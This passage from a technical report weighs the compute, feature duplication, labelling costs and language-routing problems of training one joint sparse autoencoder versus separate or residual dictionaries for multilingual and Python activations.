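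The whole Gemma Scope suite is a better test of the formula. Applying it to every combination of model, layer, site and width that Lieberum and colleagues list gives about 1.2 × 10²² operations for one level of sparsity. They released an average of four or five levels per combination, so the total is between 16% and 19% of the computation used to train GPT-3. They report using over 20%. Tuning runs and the computation needed to run the Gemma models could explain the difference, although running the models once for the whole suite adds only 1% or 2% to the estimate because so many dictionaries share the same passes.

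### Duplicated features

Eleven separate dictionaries have eleven times as many features as the standard one, but they don't represent eleven times as many concepts. In the balanced dictionary that Cohere Labs trained for Tiny Aya, 12,504 of 16,384 features were universal. If ten languages each had a separate dictionary of that width, and each learned the same universal features, nine of the ten copies would be redundant:

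$$9 \times 12{,}504 = 112{,}536.$$

Extending the estimate to a width of 32,768 requires an assumption about how the number of universal features changes with width. If about three quarters of the features are still universal, the ten language dictionaries contain about 225,000 redundant features out of 328,000. If the number of universal features stays at 12,504 and the rest are language-specific, only about 113,000 are redundant. These estimates exclude Python because the Tiny Aya study covered only natural languages.

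At the higher estimate, the ten dictionaries represent about 103,000 different features, fewer than the single wider dictionary has room for. At the lower estimate, they represent about 215,000. The separate dictionaries can also learn rarer features. By the rule of thumb from the first section, each can learn a feature that fires on one in 32,768 tokens of its language, while for the wider dictionary with equal shares, the feature must fire on about one in 11,900.

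Both estimates of duplication are probably too high, because a joint dictionary favours universal features, and one trained on Swahili alone may contain more features specific to Swahili. Judging by the seed experiments, the copies also wouldn't be exact, so a group couldn't simply find and delete them.

Residual dictionaries limit the problem by being small. If all eleven learned exactly the same 1,024 features, only 10,240 would be redundant.

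### Labelling the features

Most uses of a dictionary require descriptions of its features, and these can cost much more than training. Researchers usually get a description by showing a language model the passages on which a feature fires most strongly and asking what the passages have in common. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) estimates that describing all the roughly 25,000 features in a GPT-2 dictionary would cost $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with the larger GPT-4o.

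Scoring the descriptions costs more than writing them. Andrylie and colleagues paid about $50 to interpret 540 language-specific features with GPT-4.1, including $5 to write the descriptions and $45 to score them. The next table applies both sets of prices to the five options.

| Option | Descriptions only, GPT-4o mini | Descriptions and scores, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary, either mix | $85 | $3,000 |
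| One wider dictionary | $340 | $12,100 |
| Eleven separate dictionaries | $940 | $33,400 |
| Base and eleven residual dictionaries | $115 | $4,100 |

If the base already has labels, labeling only the residual features costs about $30 or $1,040. These are 2025 prices, so a group starting now might pay less for labels of the same quality.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a more careful method, in which a system writes a hypothesis about a feature, tests it on new text and revises it four times. This costs $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o mini, 34 times as much as a single attempt, and the paper projects a cost of up to $0.13 with the most capable models. Explaining the features in eleven separate dictionaries this way would cost about $2,200 to $47,000.

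Finding the passages also takes work. *FADE* (2025), a study of feature descriptions, reports that a larger dictionary requires more of this work in total but less per thousand features. That favours one wide dictionary over several narrow ones on the same text.

Automatic labels still need checking, especially across many languages. At Cohere Labs, one feature was labelled "Japanese politeness" but activated most strongly on a Tamil token, so the team presented only labels it had verified by hand. A checker who reads only English could miss such mistakes, or approve a label that fits a feature's English examples but not its Hindi ones.

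*DECODE* (2026) paid three experts $70 an hour to diagnose the automatic labels of a Gemma dictionary with 16,384 features. They inspected some features by hand, and software extended their judgments to the rest. At that rate, having a person spend two minutes on every feature would cost about $76,000 for a standard dictionary and about $840,000 for eleven separate ones. Checking 200 features per source would cost about $5,100, if the group could find a reader for each language.

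### Text that mixes languages

Separate dictionaries require choosing one for each piece of text. The choice is easy for a Russian news article but harder for a Hindi conversation full of English words or a Python file with Spanish comments.

In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a Qwen model mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. When the team ranked features by how active they were on that answer, a feature for Chinese stood out, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. A group with separate dictionaries for each language would probably have chosen the English one for this prompt, and it might have no such feature. The Chinese part of the activations would then have ended up mostly in the reconstruction error.

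A joint dictionary doesn't need a router, and its features can show where the language changes. In the Thai test by Cohere Labs, 29 of 30 answers stayed in Thai. The Thai features became less active only in the one answer that switched to another language.

Switching dictionaries at every change of language is possible but awkward. An activation represents a token's context as well as the token, so an English word in a Hindi sentence may need features for both languages. Features are also numbered differently in each dictionary, so it is hard to follow a concept across the switch.

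Another method is to run all the dictionaries on each token and keep the one with the smallest error. With eleven dictionaries, this takes 5.9 billion operations per token, almost as many as running Llama up to the layer. This method would also favour whichever dictionary uses the most features, unless the group first matched the dictionaries' L0.

Occasional mistakes would hardly change an average score. In the Russian experiment by Koriagin and colleagues, the fully fine-tuned dictionary had an EV of 0.829 on Russian and the English one 0.455. If a router sent a fraction $r$ of typical Russian tokens to the English dictionary, the EV would be roughly

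$$0.829 - 0.374\,r.$$

It would fall to the residual dictionary's 0.725 only when $r$ reached 28%. But a router would make most of its mistakes on mixed passages, which are the ones a study of language mixing would use.

Residual dictionaries avoid much of this problem because the base processes every token and all eleven residuals can stay active. Running them together adds less than 0.2 billion operations per token. The test with three residuals showed little interference, but nobody has tested residuals for several related languages at once. Adding the new features directly to the base worked less well in the same test. With all three sets added, L0 on Russian rose to 81, compared with 66 for the residual dictionaries, and EV on general English fell to 0.701, compared with 0.713.

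### Comments in code

A group training the autoencoders also has to decide whether comments in Python files count as Python. Suppose a fifth of the tokens in those files are English comments and documentation. If eleven sources get equal shares, Python files make up 9.1% of the mix, but 1.8 points of that are English prose. The mix is then 10.9% English and only 7.3% Python code.

A Python-only dictionary would learn some features for English prose, which would help it represent English comments. If few of its training files had Spanish comments, it would have few features for representing them. A Spanish dictionary might do no better, because it would have learned from Spanish text without code around it. A group that cares about Python files with Spanish comments could add them to the training text of a joint dictionary. With separate dictionaries, the group would have to choose whether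 to add them to the Python set, the Spanish set or both.

A dictionary could also learn the routing itself. He and colleagues point to mixture-of-experts designs, in which a router sends each activation to one part of a larger dictionary. Such a design could take as little compute to train as separate dictionaries, without needing a language label for each token. But its parts could still learn duplicate features, and an activation that mixes Spanish and Python might need features from more than one part.
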